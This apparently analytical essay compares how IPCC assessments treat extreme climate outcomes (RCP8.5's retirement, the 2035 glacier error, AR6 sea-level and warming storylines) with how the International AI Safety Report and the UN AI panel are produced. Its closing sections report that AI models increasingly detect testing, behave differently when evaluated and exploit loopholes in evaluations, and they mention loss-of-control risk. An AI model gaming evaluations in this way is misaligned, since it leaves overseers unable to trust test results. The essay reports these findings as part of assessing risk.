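| High, April version | 3.3 (2.5 to 4.4) | a little over 10% |
| High, final | 3.3 (2.6 to 4.4) | a little over 10% |
| Medium, April version | 2.8 (2.1 to 3.7) | about 2% |
| Medium, final | 2.9 (2.2 to 3.9) | about 3% |

The High scenario produces about 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2024 to 2100, half as much as SSP5-8.5. The full climate models may give somewhat different temperatures. Models that can calculate carbon dioxide concentrations from emissions will do so instead of using fixed concentrations, which will partly account for the carbon from thawing ground that earlier projections left out.

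### Trump, Pielke and the meaning of the retirement

On 16 May 2026, US president Donald Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC replied that it does not own the scenarios. McSweeney and colleagues explain that the IPCC neither designed nor retired RCP8.5, and that scenarios are not forecasts.

The IPCC's reply is correct but somewhat understates the panel's own role. The IPCC had requested the RCPs, and researchers settled on their four forcing levels after discussions at an IPCC expert meeting. The panel then featured RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 prominently in two assessments. Trump's executive order of May 2025 was closer to the truth than his post. In the order, he complained that government agencies had used RCP8.5 misleadingly and noted that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome.

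Roger Pielke Jr., who had criticised the scenario for years, made a more careful case in July. In *The Retreat Continues*, Pielke (2026) pointed out that the final High scenario has less than half the fossil carbon dioxide emissions of SSP5-8.5, and argued that tens of thousands of studies now need careful reconsideration. He also counts SSP3-7.0 among the scenarios judged implausible. The April paper names only SSP5-8.5 when it calls high emissions implausible, but Pielke's reading is reasonable, since SSP3-7.0 emits about a third more than the High scenario, which is meant to be as high as plausible. This supports the objection that he, Burgess and Ritchie had made to *Climate Endgame*'s use of SSP3-7.0.

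Whether a study needs redoing depends on what it estimated. If it estimated what 4°C of warming would do to wheat, the result still holds, because that effect doesn't depend on how likely the scenario is. If it estimated how much wheat the world would lose by 2100 without new policies, its figure is probably too high. Studies that estimate the benefits of climate policy by subtracting one scenario from another have the same problem. AR6's storyline of about 2 m of sea level rise also starts from SSP5-8.5, so the date it gives is now harder to defend than the physics behind it.

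People on both sides of the argument have treated three different claims as one: that RCP8.5 was unlikely, that researchers misused it, and that the world can no longer warm by 4°C or more.

The evidence that RCP8.5 was unlikely is strong, though researchers disagree about when it became implausible. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's objections to the coal supply it assumed would have applied from the start. Chris Smith, who helped design the new scenarios, thinks it was still plausible in 2010 and that the world has since "bent the curve" (quoted by McSweeney and colleagues). In the decade before 2011, emissions had grown by 30% and coal use by nearly 50%, so continued rapid growth did not look absurd.

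Hausfather and colleagues offer a sensible way to estimate how much of the drop in projected warming to credit to policy and technology. The average no-policy scenario in AR6's database led to about 3.5°C by 2100, and the April version of Medium leads to 2.8°C, so policy and technology may have lowered expected warming by about 0.7°C. The gap between RCP8.5 and Medium is 1.7°C, but citing all of it as progress repeats the mistake of treating RCP8.5 as "business as usual" and exaggerates how much has been achieved.

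Misuse of RCP8.5 is also well documented, and it matters more for the charge of overstatement, because an unlikely scenario does no harm when its users know that it is unlikely. Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at MIT, told Harvey that scientists' reluctance to give scenarios probabilities had left RCP8.5 "really easily misunderstood". Van Vuuren and colleagues also give no probabilities for the new scenarios, because calculating them requires judgements that researchers do not widely share. That is a real difficulty, but journalists and politicians will make their own guesses about how likely a scenario is if its developers don't provide an estimate.

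High warming has not been ruled out. The *cmip7 scenarios explainer* from WCRP, which runs CMIP, warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new High scenario. Lower emissions can still produce a lot of warming if climate sensitivity is high or if warming releases more carbon from land and sea. If the world had a 20% chance of following High and an 80% chance of following Medium, the chance of 4°C or more by 2100 would be about 5%. Stronger policies would lower that chance. Nobody can calculate the true figure from the published scenarios because their designers have not said how likely High is.

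The chance of exceeding 4°C also keeps growing after 2100. Hausfather estimates that by 2150 it reaches 25% under the Medium scenario and about 60% under High, with a 20% chance of reaching 5°C under High. Warming under High in 2150 is about the same as warming under RCP8.5 in 2100.

Readers now risk making the opposite mistake and underestimating how much warming is possible. Hausfather's summary gives a range of 1.6 to 3.3°C for the seven scenarios in 2100, but these figures are medians. The range is 1.1 to 4.4°C when uncertainty about the climate is included. Readers who took 59 cm as the IPCC's maximum for sea level rise could easily take 3.3°C as the maximum for warming.

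### Himalayan glaciers and the year 2035

RCP8.5 became misleading because of how people used it, but AR4 also contained a factual error that overstated the danger. Working Group II's chapter on Asia gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, "perhaps sooner", if warming continued at its current rate. Large glaciers there are more than 100 m thick. Even if they thinned by a metre a year, which was faster than the Himalayan average, they would lose only 28 m between 2007 and 2035.

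The date came from a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article. The chapter's next sentence predicted that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. A Russian glaciologist had published those figures in 1996, but for all glaciers outside the polar regions and for the year 2350.

During review, Japan's government asked how certain the claim was, and an expert noted that some large glaciers in the region seemed to be growing. The authors kept the date anyway, and the Review Editors did not make them justify it. In January 2010 the IPCC expressed regret and admitted that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. Later that year the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures and recommended that Review Editors enforce them more strictly.

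The date never appeared in the Summary for Policymakers, which governments approve line by line. One bad sentence in a report of nearly a thousand pages can't show that the IPCC leans towards alarm, but it counts against the view that the IPCC's procedures reliably filter out dramatic claims. Under the least-drama hypothesis, a claim this alarming should have needed unusually strong evidence, but it got through with almost none.

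## The Sixth Assessment's low-likelihood, high-impact storylines

AR4 left faster ice flow out of its main sea-level figures because the IPCC could not say how large it would be. Users of RCP8.5 made the opposite mistake by treating an extreme future as the expected one, partly because nobody had said how likely it was. In AR6, Working Group I tried to guard against both errors by describing some extreme outcomes separately from its usual ranges, under the label "low-likelihood, high-impact".

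### Two proposals from 2018

The climate scientist Rowan Sutton had been a lead author of AR5 and helped to plan AR6. A few months after AR6's authors first met, he complained in *ESD Ideas* (Sutton, 2018) that Working Group I had concentrated on likely ranges. When it mentioned the tails, it usually gave only a likelihood, such as "very unlikely", which he thought encouraged policymakers to ignore the outcome. The IPCC's likelihood scale also uses the same words for a harmlessly low climate sensitivity as for a disastrously high one.

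He suggested that the authors choose a few important quantities and describe a "physically plausible high-impact scenario" for each. They would state how likely the scenario was and, separately, what would follow if it happened, with a confidence level for each statement. He wanted scenarios that the authors judged very unlikely (a probability of at most 10%) and saw little point in more precision under deep uncertainty.

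Sutton showed how little this required by rewriting three findings from AR5 using only information already in that report. The IPCC had said in the Summary for Policymakers that a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation was very unlikely. He added the high-confidence statement that a collapse would have very large and rapid effects on the climate around the North Atlantic.

Sutton expected some colleagues to call this scaremongering. He thought this worry was "no doubt one reason" why earlier reports had kept so close to the likely range. His testimony is useful for the least-drama hypothesis because he helped write one of those reports, though he offered it only as an impression.

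A month later, Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues argued in *Storylines* (2018) for describing how an event could unfold without giving it a probability. One of their examples is a flood in the Swiss Alps in October 2011. A cold front brought two days of heavy snow, and on 10 October a warm front followed with a long, narrow band of very moist air. Rain and melted snow together caused floods and mudflows that blocked roads and a tunnel. Weather models had missed a local air circulation that more than tripled the rain and snow on some slopes.

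In a warmer climate, the same winds would carry more moisture into the mountains. Such events should become rarer in autumn and more common in winter, when frozen ground may absorb less water. An engineer can learn a lot from this about where a tunnel is vulnerable, even without knowing whether to expect the flood once in 50 years or once in 500.

Sutton wanted a likelihood attached to each scenario, whereas Shepherd and colleagues wanted none. AR6 labels its storylines "low-likelihood", though its method often does not give them a probability.

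### What governments approved

In a footnote to AR6's Summary for Policymakers, the IPCC defined low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes as those whose probability is "low or not well known" but whose effects on society and ecosystems could be high. The IPCC's *Climate Change 2021* (2021) lists a correction to the opening of its own definition, from "Events" to "Outcomes/events", to match the approved text. The new wording better fits slow changes, such as the loss of an ice sheet.

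Section C.3 of the Summary covers these outcomes, including ice sheet collapse, abrupt changes in ocean circulation, some combinations of extreme weather, and warming well above the very likely range. Governments agreed in the section's headline that these "cannot be ruled out and are part of risk assessment".

The IPCC added that such outcomes could occur even if global warming stayed within the expected range, and that they become more probable as the world warms. It had high confidence that abrupt changes such as much faster melting in Antarctica or forest dieback could not be ruled out. A hurried reader could mistake this for high confidence that these changes will happen.

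For the Atlantic circulation, the IPCC did much as Sutton had asked. It had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100, but said that a collapse would very likely shift regional weather abruptly. Tropical rains would move south, the African and Asian monsoons would weaken, and Europe would become drier.

However, section C.3, on low-likelihood outcomes, contains no figure for how much the sea could rise or how hot the world could become. The sea-level figure is in an earlier section of the Summary, and the details of extreme warming are in the longer Technical Summary. A minister who reads only C.3 learns that ice sheets might collapse, but not whether that would raise sea level by 20 cm or 2 m.

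### The high-warming storyline

Box TS.3 of the Technical Summary lists the conditions for climate sensitivity to exceed 5°C, the top of AR6's very likely range. Air pollution would need to have hidden a lot of past warming, or the pattern of ocean warming would need to change in a way that strengthens feedbacks. Clouds would also need to amplify warming strongly, and reconstructions of ancient climates would need to contain large errors. The IPCC judged each condition unlikely or very unlikely.

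If the four conditions were independent and each had a 33% chance, the required combination would have about a 6% chance. If each had a 10% chance, it would be about 0.2%. The wording is therefore consistent with a thirtyfold range of probabilities, and the roughly 5% implied by AR6's very likely range is close to the top of it. The list is still more useful than a percentage alone, because it shows which discoveries should change the estimate. For example, if researchers found that the last ice age was much colder than they had thought, a very high sensitivity would become more plausible.

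To show what a low-likelihood, high-warming world would look like, AR6 used the climate models that warm the most, including those it considered too sensitive to represent the most probable future. It averaged five models near the top of the very likely range for warming, and another five above it. In the high-warming models under SSP5-8.5, most land outside the tropics warms by more than 6°C from recent temperatures by the end of the century, and the Arctic warms by more than 10°C. Even under low emissions, much of Eurasia and North America warms by 2 to 3°C in these models, about 40% more than the best estimate.

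The low-emissions result matters most for policy. Even if people kept total carbon dioxide emissions within a budget that would likely limit warming to 2°C, the world could warm by 2.5°C or more. This storyline is therefore worth taking seriously without assuming that coal use will grow for a century.

One storyline cannot cover every bad outcome, though. Rainfall depends on winds as well as warmth, so the hottest model does not always produce the largest change in rainfall. The IPCC also named a "low-likelihood, low warming" case, for a sensitivity below 2°C, but Box TS.3 explores only the high side. This choice deliberately broke with the symmetry Sutton had criticised, and it was reasonable if damage rises faster than temperature.

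### Two metres by 2100

AR6 used its new category most fully for sea level. These are the IPCC's figures for SSP5-8.5, in metres above the average for 1995–2014:

| Year | Without the most uncertain ice processes | With them |
|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 0.63 to 1.01 (likely) | approaching 2 |
| 2150 | 0.98 to 1.88 (likely) | about 5 |
| 2300 | 1.7 to 6.8 | up to 16 |

The central estimate for 2100 is 0.77 m. The IPCC had medium confidence in the likely ranges and low confidence in the larger figures, which it said "cannot be ruled out".

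The larger figures for sea level rise depend on several processes that would speed up ice loss. Floating ice shelves around Antarctica would break up earlier than the models project. Glaciers would then retreat unstably into deeper water in many places, and tall ice cliffs might collapse. Greenland could also melt faster at the surface or send ice to the sea more quickly. Together, according to the IPCC, these processes could add more than a metre to the rise by 2100.

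In AR5, the IPCC had medium confidence that a collapse of the vulnerable parts of Antarctica would add no more than several tenths of a metre to sea level this century. AR6's figure also includes Greenland, so the two don't cover exactly the same processes. But the possible addition grew a great deal in eight years, while the likely range barely moved. Someone who followed only the likely range would have missed the main change in what the IPCC thought possible.

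The range for 2150 also assumes that the flow of ice into the sea does not speed up after 2100. AR4 had made much the same assumption. AR6 stated the assumption openly and gave a much larger figure alongside the range.

### Combining four estimates

Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues explain in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (2023) how the AR6 team combined conflicting estimates. Several of these researchers had worked on AR6, and two, Oppenheimer and O'Reilly, had criticised AR4's treatment of ice. The paper distinguishes uncertainty that a single probability distribution can express from ambiguity, a form of deep uncertainty in which reasonable experts draw very different distributions from the same facts.

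The AR6 team had four distributions for sea level in 2100, which differed in how they treated the ice sheets. The first used a comparison of detailed ice-sheet models, and the second used simpler calculations of how Antarctica responds to warming. The third used a model that allows ice cliffs to collapse. The fourth used expert elicitation of the kind Bamber and colleagues had carried out.

Averaging the four would have required the team to decide how much to trust each one. Instead they used a probability box, or p-box, which takes the lowest and the highest value that any of the distributions gives for each percentile. An example with invented figures shows the effect:

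| Method | 17th percentile (m) | 83rd percentile (m) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| D | 0.7 | 1.7 |

If the team has medium confidence only in methods A and B, it builds the p-box from those two, which gives a range of 0.6 to 1.0 m. Each method puts at least 66% of its probability inside that range, so the team can call it likely without choosing between the methods. Adding C and D extends the box to 1.7 m. AR6 called only the medium-confidence range likely and gave no likelihood for the wider one.

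A p-box keeps the highest value that any admitted method supports, so adding a method can widen the box but never narrow it. This is almost the reverse of the kind of consensus that can lower an upper bound.

The drawback is that one outlying method can set the top of the range, which therefore depends heavily on which methods the team includes. The two more alarming methods in AR6 are also less independent than they look, because early results on collapsing ice cliffs may have influenced the specialists too. If later research makes cliff collapse this century less credible, as the 2024 simulation of Thwaites Glacier does, both distributions may be too high.

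### How to read the dashed curve

The Summary's sea-level chart shows the storyline as a dashed curve far above the shaded likely ranges, so even a reader who only glances at it will see that the sea could rise much further than those ranges. This was an improvement on AR4, which put its warning about ice in the text below a table. Kopp and colleagues point out that figures and tables get more attention than text, both while authors and governments are working on a report and after it is published.

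Readers may still mistake the dashed curve for a worst case. The IPCC explains in the caption that it is the 83rd percentile of projections that include the uncertain ice processes. By 2150 this percentile reaches 4.8 m and the 95th percentile, given only in the Technical Summary, reaches 5.4 m, but neither is a maximum. This misreading was foreseeable, because readers had already mistaken AR4's 59 cm and the top of AR5's likely range for upper limits.

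The top of a p-box is the highest 83rd percentile among the methods, so only someone who fully trusts the most pessimistic method should put the chance of the sea rising above the curve under SSP5-8.5 at one in six. In the invented example, method D gives a 17% chance of more than 1.7 m. If C gives 5%, and A and B give almost no chance, someone who trusted all four equally would put the chance between 5 and 6%, which would make 1.7 m roughly the 94th or 95th percentile.

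### Unlikely or unknown

AR6's category contains some outcomes with a fairly well-known low probability and others with a probability that nobody knows:

| Outcome | What AR6 implies about its probability |
|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity above 5°C | about 5%, if the probability outside the very likely range splits evenly |
| Several large volcanic eruptions within decades | low, but possible to estimate from past eruptions |
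| Abrupt collapse of the Atlantic circulation before 2100 | no figure; medium confidence that it will not happen |
| Sea level approaching 2 m by 2100 | no figure; low confidence |

Volcanic eruptions show most clearly the difference between predicting when an event will happen and estimating how likely it is. The IPCC reports that eruptions big enough to reduce the energy entering the climate system by at least 1 watt per square metre have occurred about twice a century over the past 2,500 years. If they happen independently, the chance of five or more in a century is about 5%. The IPCC left eruptions out of its illustrative scenarios because nobody can predict their timing, but an insurer could still price the risk.

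No record of past events gives a rate for the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet under rapid human-caused warming. A government that knows a risk is 5% can work out what protection is worth. If it has no idea whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%, it may do better to pay for monitoring or choose measures that would be useful either way. Calling both risks "low-likelihood" hides that choice and suggests that scientists have found the second risk to be small.

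"Cannot be ruled out" is also a very weak criterion, since it applies to outcomes with a chance of one in ten and one in a million alike. Sutton's limit of 10% would have narrowed the range, but the IPCC had to withdraw a limit of this kind for the AMOC, which shows the danger of setting one.

AR6 could have avoided both problems for sea level by reporting, in the Summary, the chance each of the four methods gave to a rise above, say, 1.5 m. That would not have required pretending that the methods agreed, and it would have shown readers how much the chance depends on which method they trust.

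### From the IPCC to the sea wall

Coastal engineers rarely work directly from an IPCC chart. Kopp and colleagues describe how national or regional bodies adapt the IPCC's projections, sometimes with few changes, and policymakers then reduce them to a handful of sea levels for building codes and land-use plans. Each step simplifies the information, and a low-confidence curve without a probability is easy to drop because cost–benefit analysis has no way to include it.

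Kopp and colleagues expect AR6's approach to make planners' work easier because it shows both kinds of uncertainty in the charts and tables that other bodies copy. That is plausible, but several of them helped design the approach, and they were describing their hopes for it.

Planners can use a storyline that has no probability attached by working backwards from a decision. Suppose a city is building a barrier designed for 1.5 m of sea level rise. Stronger foundations would cost an extra $100 million and let engineers raise the barrier later, while replacing a barrier with ordinary foundations would cost $1 billion. Ignoring interest, the stronger foundations are worth it if the chance of needing a higher barrier is above 10%.

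The city's decision then depends heavily on which of the four methods it uses. A smooth curve through AR6's central estimate and likely range for SSP5-8.5 gives a chance of about 1% or less that the sea will rise by more than 1.5 m by 2100. The specialists whom Bamber and colleagues questioned gave a one in six chance of more than 1.74 m in a world 5°C warmer. The city should buy the foundations if it trusts the specialists and expects that much warming, and save its money if it trusts the models. The storyline gives its engineers a reason to consider the foundations, but they can't use it to decide whether to buy them.

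Dutch planners were already working this way before AR6. According to Shepherd and colleagues, the Netherlands' Delta Commission had scientists build a plausible account of how each cause of sea-level rise might develop under extreme warming. When other researchers later published higher projections, the Dutch Delta Programme commissioned a study of what those projections would mean for the country's safety. The Dutch expect to change their defences as evidence comes in, so they can take an extreme projection seriously without building for it at once.

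AR6 supports this kind of planning by estimating when sea level might pass a given height. If the most uncertain ice processes are left out, sea level is likely to pass 0.5 m between about 2070 and 2090 under SSP5-8.5, and between about 2080 and 2170 under low emissions. Someone responsible for a barrier can compare those dates with the decades it takes to plan and build a replacement.

However, a good storyline does not guarantee that anyone will pay for protection. From 1995 onwards, official reports warned in detail that a hurricane could flood New York's subway. But in 2009 the city opened a new station at South Ferry, at the tip of Manhattan, that cost about $550 million and lacked substantial flood defences. Hurricane Sandy flooded it in 2012, and it did not reopen until 2017, after repairs that cost about as much as building it.

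The same warnings did help with cheaper precautions. Before Sandy arrived, transit workers removed electrical signals from tunnels they expected to flood. Shepherd and colleagues think this may be why most of the subway was running again within a week, when it could have taken a month.

### The storylines without SSP5-8.5

The Summary's sea-level chart shows the ice storyline only as a dashed curve under SSP5-8.5, a scenario whose emissions scenario designers now consider implausible. The Technical Summary adds low-confidence ranges for a low-emissions scenario, but none for the emissions levels in between, where the new High scenario lies. The implausibility of SSP5-8.5 only slightly weakens the high-warming storyline, because the IPCC also worked that one out for low emissions.

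Planners would be wrong to discard the storyline altogether. Under the High scenario, the world has about a 5% chance of warming by more than 4.4°C by 2100, a level close to the central estimate for SSP5-8.5. The ice responds to the warmth of the surrounding air and water, whatever mix of emissions and climate sensitivity produced it. Lower emissions reduce the chance of an extreme sea-level rise and may delay one, but AR6 provides no way to calculate by how much.

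This could reverse the decision for the city with the barrier. Suppose the world has a 10% chance of becoming about 5°C warmer by 2100. Suppose also that the sea has a 20% chance of rising by more than 1.5 m if that happens, and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of such a rise is then about 4%, and the stronger foundations are no longer worth $100 million if the city plans only to 2100. But foundations last longer than that, and AR6's figures for 2150 are far higher.

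### The Paris workshop and AR7

From 26 to 28 November 2025, the IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates international climate research, held a workshop in Paris on high-impact events and tipping points. AR7's authors met there the following week. The draft proceedings, included in the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026), are recommendations from the participants that the IPCC has neither reviewed nor endorsed.

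The participants agreed that "low likelihood" misleads readers into thinking that the IPCC has assessed the likelihood and found it to be low. They proposed the term "High Impact Potential" (HIP) events instead, for events whose probability is not well known and whose consequences would be severe and large-scale. The term covers slow changes such as permafrost thaw and sea-level rise.

The new definition stops authors from presenting an unknown risk as a small one. But it seems to leave out catastrophes whose low probability scientists can estimate, such as a cluster of volcanic eruptions. AR7 will need another name for those, or they could get less attention than they did in AR6.

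Two other proposals would change what counts as a tipping point or an abrupt change. AR6's glossary defines an abrupt change by comparing its speed with the system's own history. The participants would call a change abrupt when the system's response speeds up out of proportion to its cause. Under that definition, a collapse of the Atlantic circulation that took 80 years could count as abrupt, although AR6's statement about an abrupt collapse before 2100 did not cover it. They also wanted the definition of tipping to identify the system that tips, and to require self-reinforcing changes that are abrupt or "not reversible on human timescales". They did not settle how long a human timescale is.

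The participants also recommended using storylines more, including some that all three Working Groups would develop together. Working Group I could describe a world where the Amazon rainforest has died back or the Atlantic circulation has collapsed, and Working Group II could follow the effects on food, water and health. Working Group III could test whether plans that rely on hydropower or forests would still work there. The participants preferred studies of tipping under realistic emissions to experiments that start from a pre-industrial climate. They also asked authors to look at individual model runs as well as averages, since chance can decide whether a system tips.

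Much of this addresses the complaint in *Climate Endgame* that researchers seldom study how one disaster leads to another. One of the workshop's examples is heat and drought striking several major farming regions at once and causing a global food shortage. But none of the 49 recommendations to the Working Groups is to estimate how many people could die or how likely societies are to collapse.

AR7 will be the first IPCC assessment to give these subjects their own chapter, Chapter 8 of the Working Group I report. The chapter's planned title still contains "low-likelihood high impact events", the wording that workshop participants wanted to replace. A preliminary draft was submitted in February 2026, and outside experts have since reviewed the first full draft.

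## How the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel on AI are written

The IPCC did not give extreme outcomes their own category until its sixth assessment. Two newer groups now assess artificial intelligence for governments, and both have had to write from the start about catastrophes that have never happened. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 30 countries agreed to build a shared assessment of the most advanced AI. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and its first findings appeared in July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

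Neither group took over the IPCC's best-known rule, that government delegates must approve the summary line by line.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | governments | the chair | the panel, within the General Assembly's mandate |
| Who chooses the authors | a Bureau that governments elect | the chair | the Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints |
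| Who settles the wording | governments and authors for the summary, authors for the chapters | the chair and writers | the panel's members |
| Time between full reports | five to seven years | about a year | a year |

### A chair with the final word

The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, to chair the International AI Safety Report. His team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

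The rules for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, but only about 30 of them wrote it, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The chair has ultimate responsibility for that edition, and the writers jointly had "full discretion" over its content. Like IPCC reports, it makes no policy recommendations.

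Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one member, according to Bengio and colleagues. The United States is not among the 29, although it has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Under the 2024 rules, the chair tries to reach consensus with the panel and decides alone if that fails. Members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. A single nominee therefore can't block a sentence the way Saudi Arabia did when governments approved AR6's last summary. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's role as "technical feedback only".

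Specialists review early drafts of each part. The advisory panel then reviews the whole draft, as do a group of senior researchers and people from companies and civil society. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all commented on the second edition. The writers adopt suggestions where they think it appropriate. The IPCC publishes every comment with a reply, but the 2024 rules do not require the writers to do this. Unless the writers choose to, outsiders cannot check whether a company's objection changed a finding about its own products.

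The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the official page for the first edition, denies any "industry or government influence over the content". It also says that the writers included feedback from industry leaders where needed, which is consistent with the denial only if "influence" means control.

The report is faster to produce because it has no approval session. The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025 and came out two months later, whereas Working Group I's cut-off for AR6 was about six months before publication. Annual editions still proved too slow, so in October 2025 Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced short "Key Updates" between them, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The second update, on risk management and technical safeguards, followed on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update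 of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

### Forty members from 2,600 applicants

Governments created the UN panel by adopting the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel is to have 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write one report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not join. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

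More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, about 1.5%, while the IPCC appointed 18% of its nominees for AR7. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) names the United States and Paraguay as the opponents. Two Americans sit on the panel despite the US vote against it.

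Once the members are in place, governments have no formal power over what they write. The United Nations says the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Governments can still influence the panel less directly. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views, and in 2027 governments may decide whether the panel continues under its present terms.

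The resolution contains no rule for agreeing on the text or recording dissent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and settled for a vague resolution. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed an advisory council that would review the annual report and could add footnotes, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy, but governments did not include one.

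The members of the United Nations panel instead state in their first report that the text represents "a broad consensus" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". They don't identify the points that some members reject, so a reader can't tell whether all 40 supported a given sentence or only 25 did.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticize the panel on the grounds that its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. They want it to publish how it reaches conclusions, including what counts as consensus and how it handles minority views. This seems a modest request. The panel avoids one source of pressure because it has no line-by-line approval, but readers know much less about how it settled its wording than about how the IPCC settles its own.

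The panel had little time to work out such rules. It first met in March 2026 and finished its report in about three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. It plans to consult outside experts more widely now that the report is out, whereas IPCC reports go through two rounds of outside review before publication.

The two AI assessments are not independent. Bengio, who chairs the AI Safety Report, also co-chairs the UN panel. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 AI Safety Report, and the panel cites that report for several of its statements about severe risks. Agreement between the two assessments is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups of experts would be.

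### The evidence dilemma

Both groups organise their advice around what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks takes time to collect. A government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may act too late.

An invented example shows when the dilemma matters. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would prevent a $100 billion disaster, and there is a 2% chance that the danger is real. Never acting has an expected cost of $2 billion, so buying the safeguard now is better than never acting. But the government could also wait for research to show whether the danger is real, and buy the safeguard only if it is.

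| Chance that a real danger strikes before the research is finished | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|
| 0% | $20 million |
| 10% | about $220 million |
| 50% | about $1 billion |
| 90% | about $1.8 billion |

With these numbers, waiting is the better policy unless the danger, if real, has about an even chance of striking before the research is finished. The case for early action therefore depends on how soon the disaster could strike as well as how bad it would be. Even a large danger poses no great dilemma if it grows slowly and gives plenty of warning.

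AI does move fast. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which the length of software tasks that AI systems could complete doubled about every seven months, and the United Nations panel puts the doubling time at four to seven months. At those rates, if a study takes a year to reach an assessment, the newest systems can handle tasks three to eight times as long as the systems in the study could. The amount of carbon dioxide in the air rises by less than 1% in a year, so a year-old measurement is still nearly accurate when an IPCC author uses it.

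This is one reason the 2024 rules allow high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed. The IPCC may also use government and industry reports, but AI assessors depend on such sources much more. Much of the evidence on AI in real cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own security analyses, and much of what is known about biological risk comes from tests developers run before releasing a model. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves.

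The assessors have no record of past events for dangers that future systems might pose, so they use modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical arguments. They admit that this evidence is weaker than the evidence on, for example, AI-generated media. Admitting this lets them include a danger before anyone has observed it. AR4 required stronger evidence when it left faster ice flow out of its main figures.

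Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN panel warns against developers assessing themselves but relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The complaint is fair about companies' safety tests, but weaker about another of their examples, the estimated doubling time, because that estimate comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator.

A more basic problem is that the tests are becoming less reliable. Both groups of assessors report that AI models can increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may then perform differently, a problem glaciologists do not have when they measure ice sheets.

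### Severe risks in the 2026 edition

The January 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do, partly to avoid repeating the work of the UN panel. The change leaves more room for severe dangers, but it does not mean the writers came to think them more likely. It would therefore be a mistake to infer the writers' views from how often they mention these dangers, just as it is a mistake to infer the IPCC's views from how often it mentions different temperatures.

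The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Its main finding is that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks", though they are improving in relevant areas such as working without supervision. The report calls loss of control a risk "whose likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain".

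Bengio and colleagues add that, since the first edition, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. This makes the main finding less certain than it sounds, because what people know about current systems' abilities comes largely from such tests. An IPCC author would have had to attach a confidence level to the finding, but Bengio and colleagues give none. The finding also concerns models that researchers had studied by late 2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones.

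On biological and chemical weapons, the International AI Safety Report says that AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they "could not exclude the possibility" that the models would help novices make such weapons. The report says it is hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still holds novices back.

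The phrase is as uninformative about probability as AR6's "cannot be ruled out". Estimating the danger requires knowing how many groups attempt an attack and how much AI improves their chances, and the executive summary estimates neither. If ten groups try each year and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of an attack in a given year is about 1%. If AI raises each group's chance to 1%, the yearly risk is almost 10%, but if no group tries, better instructions make no difference.

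The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger because attacks are already happening. Criminals and state-linked groups use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. They report more evidence of real attacks than in the first edition, but do not estimate the chance of an attack that would disable a country's power grid or hospitals.

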